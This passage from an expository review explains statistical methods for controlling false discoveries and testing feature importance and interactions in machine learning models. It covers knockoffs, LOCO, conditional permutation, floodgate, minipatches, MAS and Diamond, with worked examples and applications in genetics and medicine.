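The smaller group was part of the larger one, so this was not an independent replication. Still, the two methods with a 10% target differed clearly.

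The Benjamini–Hochberg result probably comes from counting variants first and merging neighbours afterwards. Suppose a list contains 90 variants clustered around nine real signals and ten false variants scattered elsewhere. Only 10% of the variants are false, but merging each cluster into one region leaves 19 regions, ten of them false. KnockoffZoom avoids this by defining the blocks in advance and controlling the error rate for whole blocks.

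For glaucoma, the standard method found five regions, but KnockoffZoom found none at any level, possibly because a 10% limit requires a list of at least ten findings.

Sesia and colleagues argue that their findings point to causal variants if there are no unmeasured confounders. Genetics has an advantage here because a disease does not change the genome a person inherited. But if the biologically important variant was not measured, a measured neighbour can be a true discovery without having an effect of its own. Like other forms of error control, knockoffs do not remove artefacts.

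The need for individual people's data had kept many geneticists from using knockoffs, but newer versions work without it. GhostKnockoffs uses only the summary results of a genetic study, such as p-values and directions of effect, and the correlations between variants in a reference group. *Robust inference with GhostKnockoffs in genome-wide association studies* combined nine studies of Alzheimer's disease this way and found 41 regions at an FDR of 10%, including 23 that conventional tests, with their stricter limit, had missed. Chu, He and Sabatti (2025), in *It's a wrap*, use summary results to turn the output of a standard study into a list of distinct signals.

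### When the model of the features is wrong

In practice, researchers have to estimate the distribution of the features. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, worked out how much an error in this estimate can raise the FDR. Imagine an observer who knows the true distribution and tries to tell a null feature from its knockoff. With perfect knockoffs, the odds of picking the real one are 1 to 1. If the odds are never better than e^ε to 1 for any null feature, the FDR is at most

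q × e^ε.

For example, with a 10% limit and odds of 1.5 to 1, the FDR is at most 15%. If the odds sometimes exceed e^ε, the bound increases by the probability that they do. Barber and colleagues also proved that no general guarantee can be much better when the errors are small. However, the bound describes the worst case, and the scores researchers use would rarely be sensitive to every flaw in the knockoffs.

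Each patient gives the observer more evidence, so a larger study needs more accurate knockoffs. For Gaussian features, Barber and colleagues showed that it is enough to estimate the distribution from a separate group much larger than n × s × (ln p)², where n is the number of patients in the study, p is the number of features, and s is the largest number of features to which any one feature is directly linked. With 1,000 features and s = 5, this product is about 240 times the number of patients. Geneticists may come close to that, but few other medical researchers can. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may also work.

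In an early simulation, Candès and colleagues deliberately worsened their estimate of the correlations between features until its error was nearly as large as the correlations and variances themselves. The FDR stayed below the 10% target, and power fell only slightly. They suggested that a bad estimate of this kind mainly makes the method conservative. But neighbouring features in that simulation had a correlation of only 0.3.

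Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *When Knockoffs fail*, found much worse results with strongly correlated data. They used brain scans of people doing seven tasks. For each of the 42 ordered pairs of tasks, they fitted a model to one task, treated its weights as the truth, and used them to simulate outcomes for the other task's scans, so that they could count the false discoveries. With Gaussian knockoffs, all five methods they tested exceeded their error limits.

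Blain and colleagues also proposed a way to detect poor knockoffs without knowing which features truly matter. They train a classifier to tell the real data from the knockoffs. If the knockoffs are good, the classifier should be right about half the time. It was right 95% of the time for the Gaussian knockoffs of the brain scans.

They then made knockoffs by instead predicting each feature from all the others and adding the prediction error from another, randomly chosen scan. With these knockoffs, the classifier was right only 51% of the time, and the error rates returned to the expected level. Passing this test does not prove that knockoffs are valid, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

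*Deep Knockoffs* describes a more direct check, in which a team keeps its real features, simulates outcomes from a formula it chooses, and runs the whole procedure many times. The team knows which features the formula uses, so it can measure the FDR. This check uses the real correlations between features, and any team can run it before looking at the real outcomes. The result may depend on the formula, so a team should try several.

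*FDR-Controlled Variable Selection for Generalized Linear Models and Cox Regression* (2026) avoids modelling the features and needs no p-values. It adds artificial noise features, called dummies, that compete with the real ones for selection. The method builds up a model one feature at a time, stops early, repeats this with new dummies, and uses the competition to estimate the FDR. By Shah and Peters's theorem, though, it needs some other assumption to test the conditional null hypothesis. It works with a specified form of outcome model, such as logistic regression, which is the kind of assumption that model-X knockoffs were meant to avoid.

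### When the list changes from run to run

Knockoffs are generated randomly, so making a new set can produce a different list of selected features from the same data. Candès and colleagues saw this in data on Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease. The data covered 377,749 genetic variants in 1,917 patients and 2,996 healthy people. The researchers grouped the variants into 71,145 clusters, tested one representative of each, and ran the procedure ten times with an FDR limit of 10%.

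The ten runs produced an average of 18 clusters each, twice as many as the nine findings in the original study of these data. But of the 38 different clusters they produced, only five appeared in every run, and 11 appeared in just one.

Candès and colleagues compared the clusters with the results of a study about ten times as large. On average, about 11 of the 18 clusters in a run overlapped with a region from that study or lay close to one. Some of the other seven may be real, since the larger study may have missed some regions and other research supports a few of them. Still, at an FDR of 10%, we would expect fewer than two false clusters per run. Clusters that appeared in at least eight runs were confirmed more often (seven of ten) than those that appeared in only one (four of 11).

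One solution is to run the procedure many times and keep the features it selects often, as in stability selection. *Network knockoffs* (2026) reports that the first such method limits the expected number of false discoveries but does not directly control the FDR.

Ren and Barber solved this problem in *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) by using e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. Unlike p-values, e-values can be averaged over several runs, however strongly the runs depend on one another. For knockoffs, the limit of 1 holds only on average across the features, but that is enough to control the FDR.

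In each run, a feature that misses the threshold gets an e-value of 0. A feature that passes gets the total number of features divided by 1 plus the number with W at or below −t. In the earlier example, each of the seven reported features gets 12 / (1 + 0) = 12. The team averages the e-values over all runs and looks for the largest k such that at least k features have an average of

(number of features) / (q × k)

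or more. With a single run and q = 0.2, the cut-off for k = 7 is 12 / 1.4, or 8.6, so the team reports the same seven features as before. Now suppose the team does ten runs, in which five features pass every time and two pass only half the time, always with an e-value of 12. The averages are 12 for the five and 6 for the two. The cut-off for k = 5 is exactly 12, so the five stable features stay on the list. The other two drop out, because 6 is below the cut-off of 8.6 for seven features.

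In Ren and Barber's experiments, this method's results varied less than those of ordinary knockoffs, and its power was similar. Its actual FDR was below the target, so it may be more cautious than necessary. But averaging removes only the randomness of the knockoffs. If the model of the features is wrong, every run can contain the same error.

All these methods control only the average false share over repeated studies. Blain, Thirion and colleagues also combine several runs in *False Discovery Proportion control for aggregated Knockoffs*, but they aim to limit the false share of the reported list itself.

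### When features are nearly identical

Strong correlations reduce power even if the knockoffs are perfect. If two Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.9, the knockoff of the first must also have a correlation of 0.9 with the second, which forces it to resemble the first. If both features are equally correlated with their own knockoffs, that correlation cannot be lower than 2 × 0.9 − 1, or 0.8. For two features with a correlation of 0.99, the minimum is 0.98. The model can then hardly distinguish a feature from its knockoff, and W will be close to zero even if the feature matters.

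When there are many features, the construction method affects how closely knockoffs resemble their originals. In the Crohn's disease data, knockoffs from the simplest Gaussian method had an average correlation of 0.92 with their originals. A method designed to make each knockoff as different as possible from its original reduced this to 0.43.

But better construction cannot always solve the problem. *Whiteout* (Li and Fithian, 2021) shows that the original version of knockoffs for linear models amounts to adding random noise to the estimated weights. For some patterns of correlation, the necessary noise hides most of the signal, whatever knockoffs and scores the team chooses.

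Any conditional test has this problem with near-copies, which is why Candès and colleagues grouped similar variants and KnockoffZoom tests whole blocks. For cardiovascular disease, KnockoffZoom reported 514 of the widest blocks but no individual variants. The data were good enough to locate hundreds of regions but not to identify the variant responsible in each. Researchers have to define the groups before looking at the outcomes, because otherwise they could draw the boundaries around chance associations.

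## How can an importance score be given a p-value or a confidence interval?

A knockoff analysis produces a list of features but doesn't measure how much each one matters. To put a p-value or a confidence interval on an importance score, researchers usually compute the score separately for many patients whose data weren't used to train the model. The spread of these scores shows how far their average could be from its true value. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

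This method has two weaknesses. Researchers have to decide what the "true value" describes, and the usual formulas can fail when that value is zero, the case that matters most for avoiding false discoveries.

### Removing a feature and refitting the model

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance is the loss in predictive accuracy when researchers refit a model without one of its features (covariates). In the version that Lei and colleagues proposed in 2018, researchers split their patients into two groups. They train one model with the feature and one without it on the first group, then compare the two models' errors for each patient in the second group.

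Suppose the second group has 400 patients. Leaving out the feature raises the squared error by 0.10 on average, and this increase has a standard deviation of 0.80 across patients. The standard error of the average is 0.80 / √400 = 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18.

A feature that affects the outcome can still have a LOCO importance close to zero. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of two features plus noise. Both features have a variance of 1, their correlation is ρ, and the first has a weight of β. Without the first feature, the best model uses the second to guess it. This guess misses a share 1 − ρ² of the first feature's variance, so the first feature's importance is

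β²(1 − ρ²).

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (Wen, Ren and Zou, 2026) uses this case to show how correlation between features shrinks LOCO scores. With β = 1, the importance is 1 if the features are uncorrelated, but only about 0.1 if their correlation is 0.95. The first feature affects the outcome equally in both cases, but in the second the model can use the other feature in its place. A low LOCO score therefore means that the model can do without the feature, which may still affect the outcome.

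The interval also describes only the two models the team fitted, which depend on one random split of the data. *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Allen, 2025) lists this dependence among the method's disadvantages, along with the loss of power from splitting and the computation needed to refit the model for each feature. Scoring 1,000 features, for example, requires fitting 1,001 models.

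### Why the estimate collapses at zero

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a feature's importance as the accuracy of the best possible prediction from all the features minus the accuracy of the best possible prediction without that feature. This is a property of the population, not of any fitted model, and a team can estimate it with any algorithm that predicts well.

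No fitted model is the best possible one, but small differences between its predictions and the best ones raise its mean squared error only slightly. If the predictions typically differ by 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, higher. For the confidence interval to be valid in large samples, this typical difference has to shrink faster than 1/n^¼ as the number of patients, n, grows, so that its square shrinks faster than the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n.

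Overfitting causes a separate bias, because a flexible model looks more accurate on its own training patients than on new ones. Williamson and colleagues remove this bias with cross-fitting. As in cross-validation, they hold out each part of the data in turn and measure accuracy on it with a model trained on the other parts.

Even with cross-fitting, the p-value can be unreliable when a feature has no importance. The best model with the feature and the best model without it are then the same, so they make the same error for every patient. As the study grows, the estimated importance shrinks towards zero, and so does its standard error. Their ratio does not follow the normal distribution that the p-value relies on. Depending on the algorithms, the test may produce too many false findings or almost none.

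Williamson and colleagues therefore split the data a second time. They measure accuracy with the feature in one half of the patients and without it in the other. The two halves differ by chance, so the difference between the two accuracies has ordinary random variation even if the feature has no importance.

This protection reduces the test's power. For example, a team might study the two features with a correlation of 0.95 in 1,000 patients, with normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 and fitted models that are as good as possible. If the team measures both errors on the same patients, the importance of 0.1 is nearly five standard errors from zero. If it measures each error on a separate half of the patients, the importance is only about one standard error from zero, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it in about 27% of studies. Raising the power to 80% would take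 about 5,700 patients.

In a very large study, even a negligible importance can be statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues also offer a test of whether the importance exceeds a minimum the team chose in advance. Their tests require that the features together have some predictive value, which may not be true when every signal is very weak.

### Shuffling only the unpredictable part of a feature

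Conditional permutation avoids refitting the model. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) predicts a feature from all the others, usually with a random forest, and subtracts this prediction from the real value. The remainder is the part that the other features can't explain. The method shuffles only this remainder among the patients, adds it back to the feature's predicted values, and measures how much the model's error grows.

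Ordinary shuffling can produce false findings even with unlimited test data. Suppose the outcome equals the first feature plus noise, the second feature is irrelevant, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. A model trained on limited data might give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The weight on the irrelevant feature does little harm, because that feature is similar enough to the first to make up for most of the first's missing weight. Shuffling the irrelevant feature removes this similarity and raises the mean squared error by 0.018. Testing on more patients doesn't reduce this increase, so with enough of them the irrelevant feature is certain to test as significant. A conditional shuffle preserves the correlation between the two features, so the expected increase is zero.

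*Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) notes that conditional permutation and LOCO have the same population target. With squared error, the conditional permutation score is twice the LOCO score, so it also shrinks when another feature can substitute for the important one.

Chamma and colleagues compared the two kinds of shuffling in simulations with 300 observations and 100 features. As the correlation between features rose to 0.8, ordinary shuffling marked more than 5% of the irrelevant features as significant, while conditional shuffling stayed at the 5% target. Both methods ranked the features almost equally well, so the ranking from ordinary shuffling was useful even though its significance cut-off was unreliable. In a wider comparison, LOCO also controlled false positives but had low power.

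They then predicted the ages of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank from brain scans and social information. Ordinary shuffling identified 66 brain measurements as important, but 16 of them were not important under conditional shuffling. Nobody knows which of the 16 are irrelevant, but ordinary shuffling should produce false findings among brain measurements that overlap.

The method needs one main model and one smaller model per feature. Its p-values are valid in large samples if the main model learns to ignore irrelevant features and the smaller models describe the correlations well. Chamma and colleagues report that the score's standard error does not vanish when the true importance is zero. But Wen and colleagues show that the standard error of a closely related score does vanish when both errors come from the same patients, so on this point the simulations support the method more than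 the theory does.

### A lower bound that a bad model cannot inflate

Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, use a formula that can underestimate a feature's importance but never overestimate it, however bad the model is. Call the feature X, the other features Z, the outcome Y and the model's prediction μ. They calculate

f(μ) = E[Cov(Y, μ | Z)] / √E[Var(μ | Z)].

The numerator of f(μ) measures how well changes in the prediction due to X match the outcome among people with the same Z. The denominator measures how much the prediction varies with X. For any model, f(μ) is at most the square root of the population importance, and the two are equal for the best possible model. A team can therefore train the model on one part of the data, estimate f(μ) on the other part, and subtract a margin for sampling error to get a lower confidence bound on the square root of the importance.

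In the example with a correlation of 0.95, any linear model that gives the first feature a positive weight of any size has an f(μ) of 0.31, roughly the square root of 0.1. If the model gets the sign wrong, f(μ) is negative and the team reports a lower bound of zero, which is true but uninformative.

Floodgate remains valid when a feature's true importance is zero, and it needs only one model. However, as with knockoffs, the team has to know how the feature is distributed given all the others. Errors in that distribution can make floodgate's lower bound on importance too high, although an imperfect model lowers the bound, which helps offset them.

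Floodgate can show that a feature matters but not that it is unimportant, because it can't give a useful upper bound on importance. Zhang and Janson proved that, without assumptions about how the outcome depends on the features, a valid upper bound must usually exceed the true importance by at least the variance that no feature can explain. If that variance is 1, a feature with an importance of 0.1 would usually get an upper bound of at least 1.1.

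The guarantee also applies to each feature separately, so it doesn't cover a team that computes 1,000 bounds and publishes only the highest. Zhang and Janson point out that the team can safely use the first part of the data to choose which features to report.

### Intervals from thousands of small models

*Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance* (Gan, Zheng and Allen, 2022) shows how to compute LOCO without splitting the data or refitting. The method trains many small models, each on a minipatch, which is a random subset of the patients and a random subset of the features. The average of their predictions serves as the full model's prediction.

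Suppose a small model is trained on each of 1,000 minipatches, and each minipatch contains half the patients and half the features. About 500 of the models leave out a given patient, and about 250 of those also leave out a given feature. Averaging the predictions of the 500 gives a prediction for the patient that doesn't rely on training with that patient's data. Averaging the predictions of the 250 gives one that also doesn't use the feature. The difference between the errors of these two predictions is the patient's LOCO score for that feature. Once the small models are trained, scoring all the features takes almost no extra computing.

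Patients' scores depend on one another because the same patients are used for both training and testing. Gan, Zheng and Allen proved that the usual interval is still valid in large samples if no single minipatch has too much influence. The main version of their theorem requires a large number of minipatches, and the number of patients in each must grow more slowly than the square root of the total number of patients. Allen also mentions an adjustment for the standard error, which vanishes when the importance is zero.

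The interval applies to this particular collection of small models, not directly to a neural network that a hospital has already trained or to the population. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, worked out when it also holds for the population importance. Call a model's error above the best possible its excess error. With squared error, the importance for the small models and the population importance differ by the excess error of the model without the feature minus that of the model with it. If both excess errors shrink fast enough and the importance is not zero, the minipatch interval is valid for both targets. When they applied both methods to data on HIV's sensitivity to an antibody, the same three groups of viral features were among the highest-ranked.

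Allen applied minipatches to data from 507 people in a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, using the activity of 86 genes to predict how well people had been thinking shortly before death. Of the three genes Allen highlights, earlier research had linked ZFP36 and TTTY14 to Alzheimer's, while RNU1-9 had no known link and became a new candidate for study. TTTY14 is on the Y chromosome, so its activity also indicates which people are male, and we can't tell from an interval above zero whether the gene or the person's sex is responsible.

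More recent work, including *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) and *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026), replaces purely random minipatch sampling with adaptive sampling.

### Tests for Shapley values

SHAP and SAGE divide credit among features using Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. In 2020, Williamson and Feng developed confidence intervals for a population version of these values, and Williamson refers users of the R package *vimp* to that work.

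A valid test of a Shapley value tests a different hypothesis from a LOCO test. Suppose the outcome is again the first feature plus noise, and the second feature is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.95 with the first. The first feature alone explains a variance of 1, and the second alone explains 0.95², or 0.90. Once the first is in the model, the second adds nothing. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the features, so the irrelevant feature gets (0.90 + 0) / 2 = 0.45 and the real one gets 0.55.

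In a large study, both values would be significantly above zero, so even a valid test doesn't show that a feature adds information beyond the others.

These values also take a lot of computation. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and the population version requires the best possible prediction from each one, so researchers have to use a sample of subsets.

### Setting a feature to a constant

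In October 2026, Wen and colleagues proposed Model-Agnostic Selection (MAS), which controls the FDR without p-values or a model of how the features are distributed. It has five steps:

1. Divide the patients into five parts, or folds. For each fold, train a model on the other four.
2. For each feature, split the patients in the held-out fold at random into two halves, making a new split for every feature.
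3. In one half, set the feature to the same constant for everyone and measure the model's error. In the other half, measure the error with the real values. Subtract the second error from the first and average the result over the five folds.
4. Multiply this score by the model's error with the feature held constant, measured on all the held-out patients. This makes the features that matter stand out more.
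5. Report the features with scores at or above a threshold, chosen as in the knockoff filter.

A good model does not use an irrelevant feature, so setting that feature to a constant does not change its predictions. The score is then the difference in error between two random halves of the patients, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The threshold relies on this symmetry. If the team used the same patients for both errors, the score would collapse to zero, as it does with LOCO.

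Using a new split for each feature also keeps the scores of irrelevant features almost uncorrelated. Suppose a team instead used the same two halves for every feature, and the error happened to be 1.02 in the first half and 0.98 in the second. Every irrelevant feature would score about 0.04, and the team would tend to report either all of them or none.

For a linear model with standardised features, the score before step 4 has a true value of β²(1 + c²), where c is the constant. Wen and colleagues recommend a c of about 1.64, which makes the true value about 3.7β². A correlation of 0.95 reduces the LOCO importance to about 0.1β² but does not affect this value. A larger constant increases power, but it also magnifies the model's errors.

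Those errors are the method's weak point. In the earlier example, ordinary shuffling gave the irrelevant feature a false score of 0.018 when the model's weights were 0.9 and 0.1. Setting that feature to 1.64 instead raises the false score to about 0.035. Like shuffling, it also creates patients with impossible combinations of values. MAS controls the FDR only in large samples, and only if the fitted model approaches the best possible one quickly enough as the sample grows. The proof also requires the number of strong effects to grow with the number of features. MAS needs a good model of the outcome instead of the good model of the features that knockoffs need.

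### How MAS compares with knockoffs and LOCO

Wen and colleagues first tested MAS on a linear outcome with 400 observations, where 10% of the features mattered and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6. The target FDR was 20%, and all three methods in the table stayed below it. The table shows their power:

| Method | 50 features | 150 features | 250 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS | 100% | 98% | 66% |
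| Knockoffs | 95% | 92% | 55% |
| LOCO with Benjamini–Hochberg | 47% | 15% | 16% |

With 250 features, MAS fits one model per fold, or five in total, while LOCO fits at least 251. In this simulation, LOCO took more than 100 times as long. Its average FDR was also misleading because its p-values depended so strongly on one another that it selected almost no features in some runs and almost all of them in others.

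Knockoffs did better than MAS when many features had small effects. In a simulation with 300 features, of which 60 mattered, knockoffs found 96% of those 60 from 1,000 observations and MAS found 59%. When only 15 features mattered, each with a stronger effect, MAS found 94% of them from 400 observations and knockoffs found 27%. Knockoffs had more power than MAS in a non-linear simulation with normally distributed features, where the Gaussian method makes good knockoffs. When the outcome was linear, methods designed for linear models did better than both.

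The ranking changed when the features had heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution produces. With a correlation of 0.6, the FDR of Gaussian knockoffs rose to 29.5%, while MAS stayed close to the 20% target. In that simulation, the power of MAS was 46% with gradient boosting as the only prediction model and 78% with a combination of three algorithms.

Wen and colleagues also looked for HIV mutations that cause resistance to each of seven drugs. They checked the results against a list of mutations known to become more common under treatment. The list only approximates the true set of resistance mutations, so some findings counted as false may be real. Over 100 repeated runs, MAS and knockoffs kept the share of false findings within the limit for all seven drugs, while a data-splitting method designed for linear models exceeded it for four. MAS found about as many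 of the listed mutations as knockoffs did, and its results varied less between drugs.

### Which tests the software offers

*xplainfi* describes an R package that computes many of these scores, but not all of them come with a dedicated test. Conditional importance has one, which uses either knockoffs or a type of random forest that handles both numerical and categorical features. LOCO has the test that Lei and colleagues proposed. The package provides no intervals specific to SAGE. Its inventors built intervals from the variation between random orders of the features, but the package's developers left these out because nobody knows how often they contain the true value.

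Users can also apply a corrected t-test to any score by repeatedly splitting the data, refitting the model and recomputing the score. The training sets overlap, so the results are not independent. An ordinary t-test assumes they are and makes the interval too narrow, so the corrected test widens it. Other researchers have evaluated this approach for permutation importance and recommend 10 to 15 repetitions, but nobody has investigated it specifically for LOCO. The test can't remove the bias of ordinary shuffling.

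A team that tests many features still has to correct the p-values, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. MAS has FDR control built in. The table compares the methods for p features:

| Method | Target | Main assumption | Models to fit | Guarantee in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO with one split | Two fitted models | Independent test patients | p + 1 | Confidence interval, unreliable near zero |
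| Population importance, with a second split | Best possible predictions | Models approach the best quickly; features have some predictive value | p + 1 per fold | P-value and confidence interval, including at zero |
| Conditional permutation | Same as population importance, apart from a factor of two | Good models of the outcome and of each feature given the others | 1, plus a smaller one per feature | P-value |
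| Floodgate | Population importance | Known distribution of the feature given the others | 1 | Lower bound only |
| Minipatches | The collection of small models | No minipatch has too much influence | Often 1,000 or more small ones | Confidence interval |
| Population Shapley value | Average contribution over all orders | Good predictions from many subsets of features | One per subset sampled | Confidence interval, but irrelevant features can score above zero |
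| MAS | Effect of setting a feature to a constant | Model approaches the best quickly; many strong effects | 1 per fold | FDR |

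## How can a claimed interaction between features be checked?

Two recent methods check whether an interaction in a fitted model is due to chance. Diamond compares each pair of features with pairs that contain knockoffs. LENS trains a second model on other data and tests whether it learns the same pattern. Both work well on some kinds of simulated data and fail on others. Neither can show that an interaction in a model also exists in nature.

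Interactions are harder to check than single features, partly because there are so many of them. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 / 2), and 10,000 genes form about 50 million. A fitted model also contains some interaction between nearly every pair, even when the data contain none.

### What counts as an interaction

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a disease from two genes. The table gives its average predictions, with two possible versions of the last column:

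| | Gene B low | Gene B high, no interaction | Gene B high, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A low | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Gene A high | 15% | 25% | 45% |

Without an interaction, high activity of gene B adds 10 percentage points to the predicted risk whether gene A's activity is low or high. The effects are additive, meaning each prediction is a base risk plus an amount for each gene. With the interaction, high activity of gene B adds 10 points when gene A's activity is low and 30 when it is high, so no such sum can produce all four predictions.

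To isolate the interaction, we take each prediction, subtract its row mean and column mean, and add back the overall mean. This leaves +5, −5, −5 and +5 points in the version with an interaction, and four zeros in the additive version.

An interaction is hard to estimate because it is a difference between two differences. With four equal groups of patients, its standard error is twice that of gene B's average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes about four times as many patients.

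Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If the four risks were 10%, 20%, 15% and 30%, gene B would add 10 percentage points in one row and 15 in the other, which is an interaction on an additive scale. But it would double the risk in both rows, so there would be no interaction on a logarithmic scale.

### Interactions that exist only in the model

Suppose high activity in either of two genes adds 10 points to a severity score, and the effects are additive. A small decision tree might split the patients by gene A, and then split only those with high gene A by gene B. It would predict 5 points for everyone with low gene A, and 10 or 20 points for the others, so gene B would appear to matter only when gene A is high. A tree fitted to new patients could easily show the same false interaction.

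Correlated features cause a similar problem. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) includes a warning that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true relationship it approximates. For example, if the risk depends on the square of one feature and a second feature is nearly identical to the first, the model can use the product of the two instead. Its predictions will be almost as good, but it will contain a false interaction.

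Friedman and Popescu also introduced the H-statistic, a common measure of interactions. Calculated from a table like the one above, H² is the share of the variation in the predictions that additive effects cannot explain. It is 14% in the version with an interaction.

H² can be large even when the interaction is tiny, because it measures the interaction as a share of the variation in the two features' joint effect. For two irrelevant features, the average predictions for the four combinations of their values might be 20.1%, 19.9%, 19.9% and 20.1%. The interaction is only a tenth of a point, but nothing else varies, so H² is 100%. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) found that the H-statistic ranked two pairs of irrelevant features above the true interaction in their simulated data. To address this problem, Friedman and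 Popescu had suggested dividing by the variation in all the model's predictions instead.

There is also no agreed value above which H counts as strong, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out. Friedman and Popescu address this by measuring how large H gets when there are no interactions. They fit an additive model, shuffle its errors among the patients, and add them to its predictions to create artificial outcomes. They then refit the full model to many datasets made this way and compute H each time. A simpler test in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) shuffles the real outcomes. This also removes the features' separate effects, so the test cannot show how often those effects are mistaken for interactions.

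Refitting takes a lot of computation when there are many pairs. With 1,000 refits, a p-value computed by counting them cannot fall below about 0.001, and correcting for 1,225 pairs requires much smaller p-values. Gao and Sun (2026), who introduced LENS in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, calculate that keeping three interactions out of 1,225 pairs would take about 63,000 refits.

iLOCO extends leave-one-out importance to pairs. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, add up the losses in accuracy from removing each feature alone, then subtract the loss from removing both:

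- If the effects are additive and the features are independent, the result is zero.
- If a disease affects only people who carry exactly one of two gene variants, removing either variant does as much damage as removing both, so the result is positive.
- If the features are near-copies and both matter, removing one does little damage and removing both does a lot, so the result is negative.

Little and colleagues use negative scores to find important features that are correlated. But a real interaction between correlated features could produce a score near zero, because the correlation lowers the score and the interaction raises it.

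iLOCO also provides confidence intervals but, like those for leave-one-out importance, they describe only the fitted models. With enough test patients, even a chance difference between models trained with and without two irrelevant features becomes statistically significant.

### How Diamond uses knockoff pairs

Diamond appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. *A Permutation Approach to Testing Interactions in Many Dimensions* (2012) had already estimated an FDR for interactions in logistic regression. It compares how strongly two genes are correlated in each of two groups, such as patients and healthy people, and shuffles the group labels to see how large a difference chance can produce. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), though, wrote in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* that they knew of no earlier attempt to control the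 error rate when searching for interactions.

Diamond works with many kinds of model. It makes a knockoff of every feature, trains a model on the features and knockoffs together, and scores every pair of inputs except those that match a feature with its own knockoff. A quarter of the scored pairs consist of two real features. The rest contain at least one knockoff, and they show how high a false interaction can score.

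Diamond estimates the number of false interactions above a cut-off by counting the pairs above it that contain one knockoff and subtracting those that contain two. Suppose 20 pairs of real features score above the cut-off, along with five pairs that contain one knockoff and one that contains two. The estimate is 5 − 1 = 4 false interactions among the 20, or 20%.

The subtraction prevents double counting. For every false pair of two irrelevant features, we should expect three similar pairs: two in which a knockoff replaces one of the features, and one in which knockoffs replace both. Subtracting the second count from the first gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the false pair is counted once. If only one of the two features is irrelevant, there is one similar pair, with a knockoff in place of that feature.

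Chen and colleagues support this rule with simulations but do not prove that it controls the FDR. Their formula also leaves out the 1 that the ordinary knockoff filter adds as a guard against lucky scores. If no features interact and every pair is equally likely to score highest, a pair of real features will come first a quarter of the time. When that happens, no knockoff pair scores as high, so the estimated false share is zero and Diamond reports the pair. The FDR on such data is therefore at least 25%, even if the target is 20%.

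### Why Diamond has to remove the separate effects

Existing interaction scores tend to be high for two features that are each important, even if they don't interact. Suppose genes A and B have separate effects on a disease. The pair scores high, but the score falls if a knockoff replaces gene B, because the knockoff has no effect of its own. Pairs containing knockoffs therefore score lower than false pairs of real features can, and the method reports too many false interactions.

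Diamond therefore uses flexible curves to predict each pair's score from the scores of its two features, then ranks the pairs by the part of the score that this prediction does not explain.

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten formulas, each with 30 features of which only ten mattered. They generated 20,000 samples per dataset, used half for training, and repeated each simulation 20 times with a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 20%. Diamond stayed within the target with every type of model, but not when the step that removes the features' separate effects was left out.

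Diamond also stayed within the target when shuffled copies of the features replaced the knockoffs, though it found fewer real interactions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates bad knockoffs. But they seem to have generated the features independently of one another, and a shuffled copy of an independent feature is practically a valid knockoff. The test therefore doesn't show how well Diamond handles bad knockoffs when features are correlated, which is when they cause trouble.

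### Do literature searches confirm the findings?

Chen and colleagues applied Diamond to three real datasets.

The strongest evidence comes from a fruit fly dataset of 7,809 DNA sequences from embryos, with measurements of 23 proteins that bind to DNA and 13 chemical marks on the proteins that package it. The models predicted which sequences help to switch genes on. Other researchers had already listed well-established physical interactions between such proteins. Three of Diamond's top five pairs were on this list with an ordinary neural network or tree-based models, four with a simpler model called a factorisation machine, and all five with a transformer. With a sixth type of model, almost every pair had the same FDR, so no pair stood out.

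This is a fairly good check because the list existed before the analysis. Finding three of the five pairs on the list is stronger evidence if it contains few of the 630 possible pairs. However, two proteins can touch each other without having non-additive effects on a gene.

The second dataset had ten measurements from each of 442 people with diabetes. With three types of model, Diamond's top finding was an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood) in predicting how the disease would progress over a year. Chen and colleagues cite three papers that link both measurements to a higher risk of diabetes, but those links are evidence for two separate effects, not for an interaction. Judging by their titles, one of the papers is about osteoporosis in people with diabetes and another is about weight loss after stomach surgery.

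The third dataset followed 14,407 Americans examined in the early 1970s, of whom 4,785 had died by 1992. Chen and colleagues found direct support in the literature for three of the top ten pairs. The support for one of these is more convincing than in the diabetes example because the cited study found an interaction, in which sex changes how strongly a blood test for inflammation is associated with mortality.

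They explain many of the remaining pairs by "transitive effects", arguing that if protein A interacts with B, and B with C, we might expect A to interact with C too. To support an interaction between the fruit-fly proteins Twist and Zeste, they name six other proteins that interact with both.

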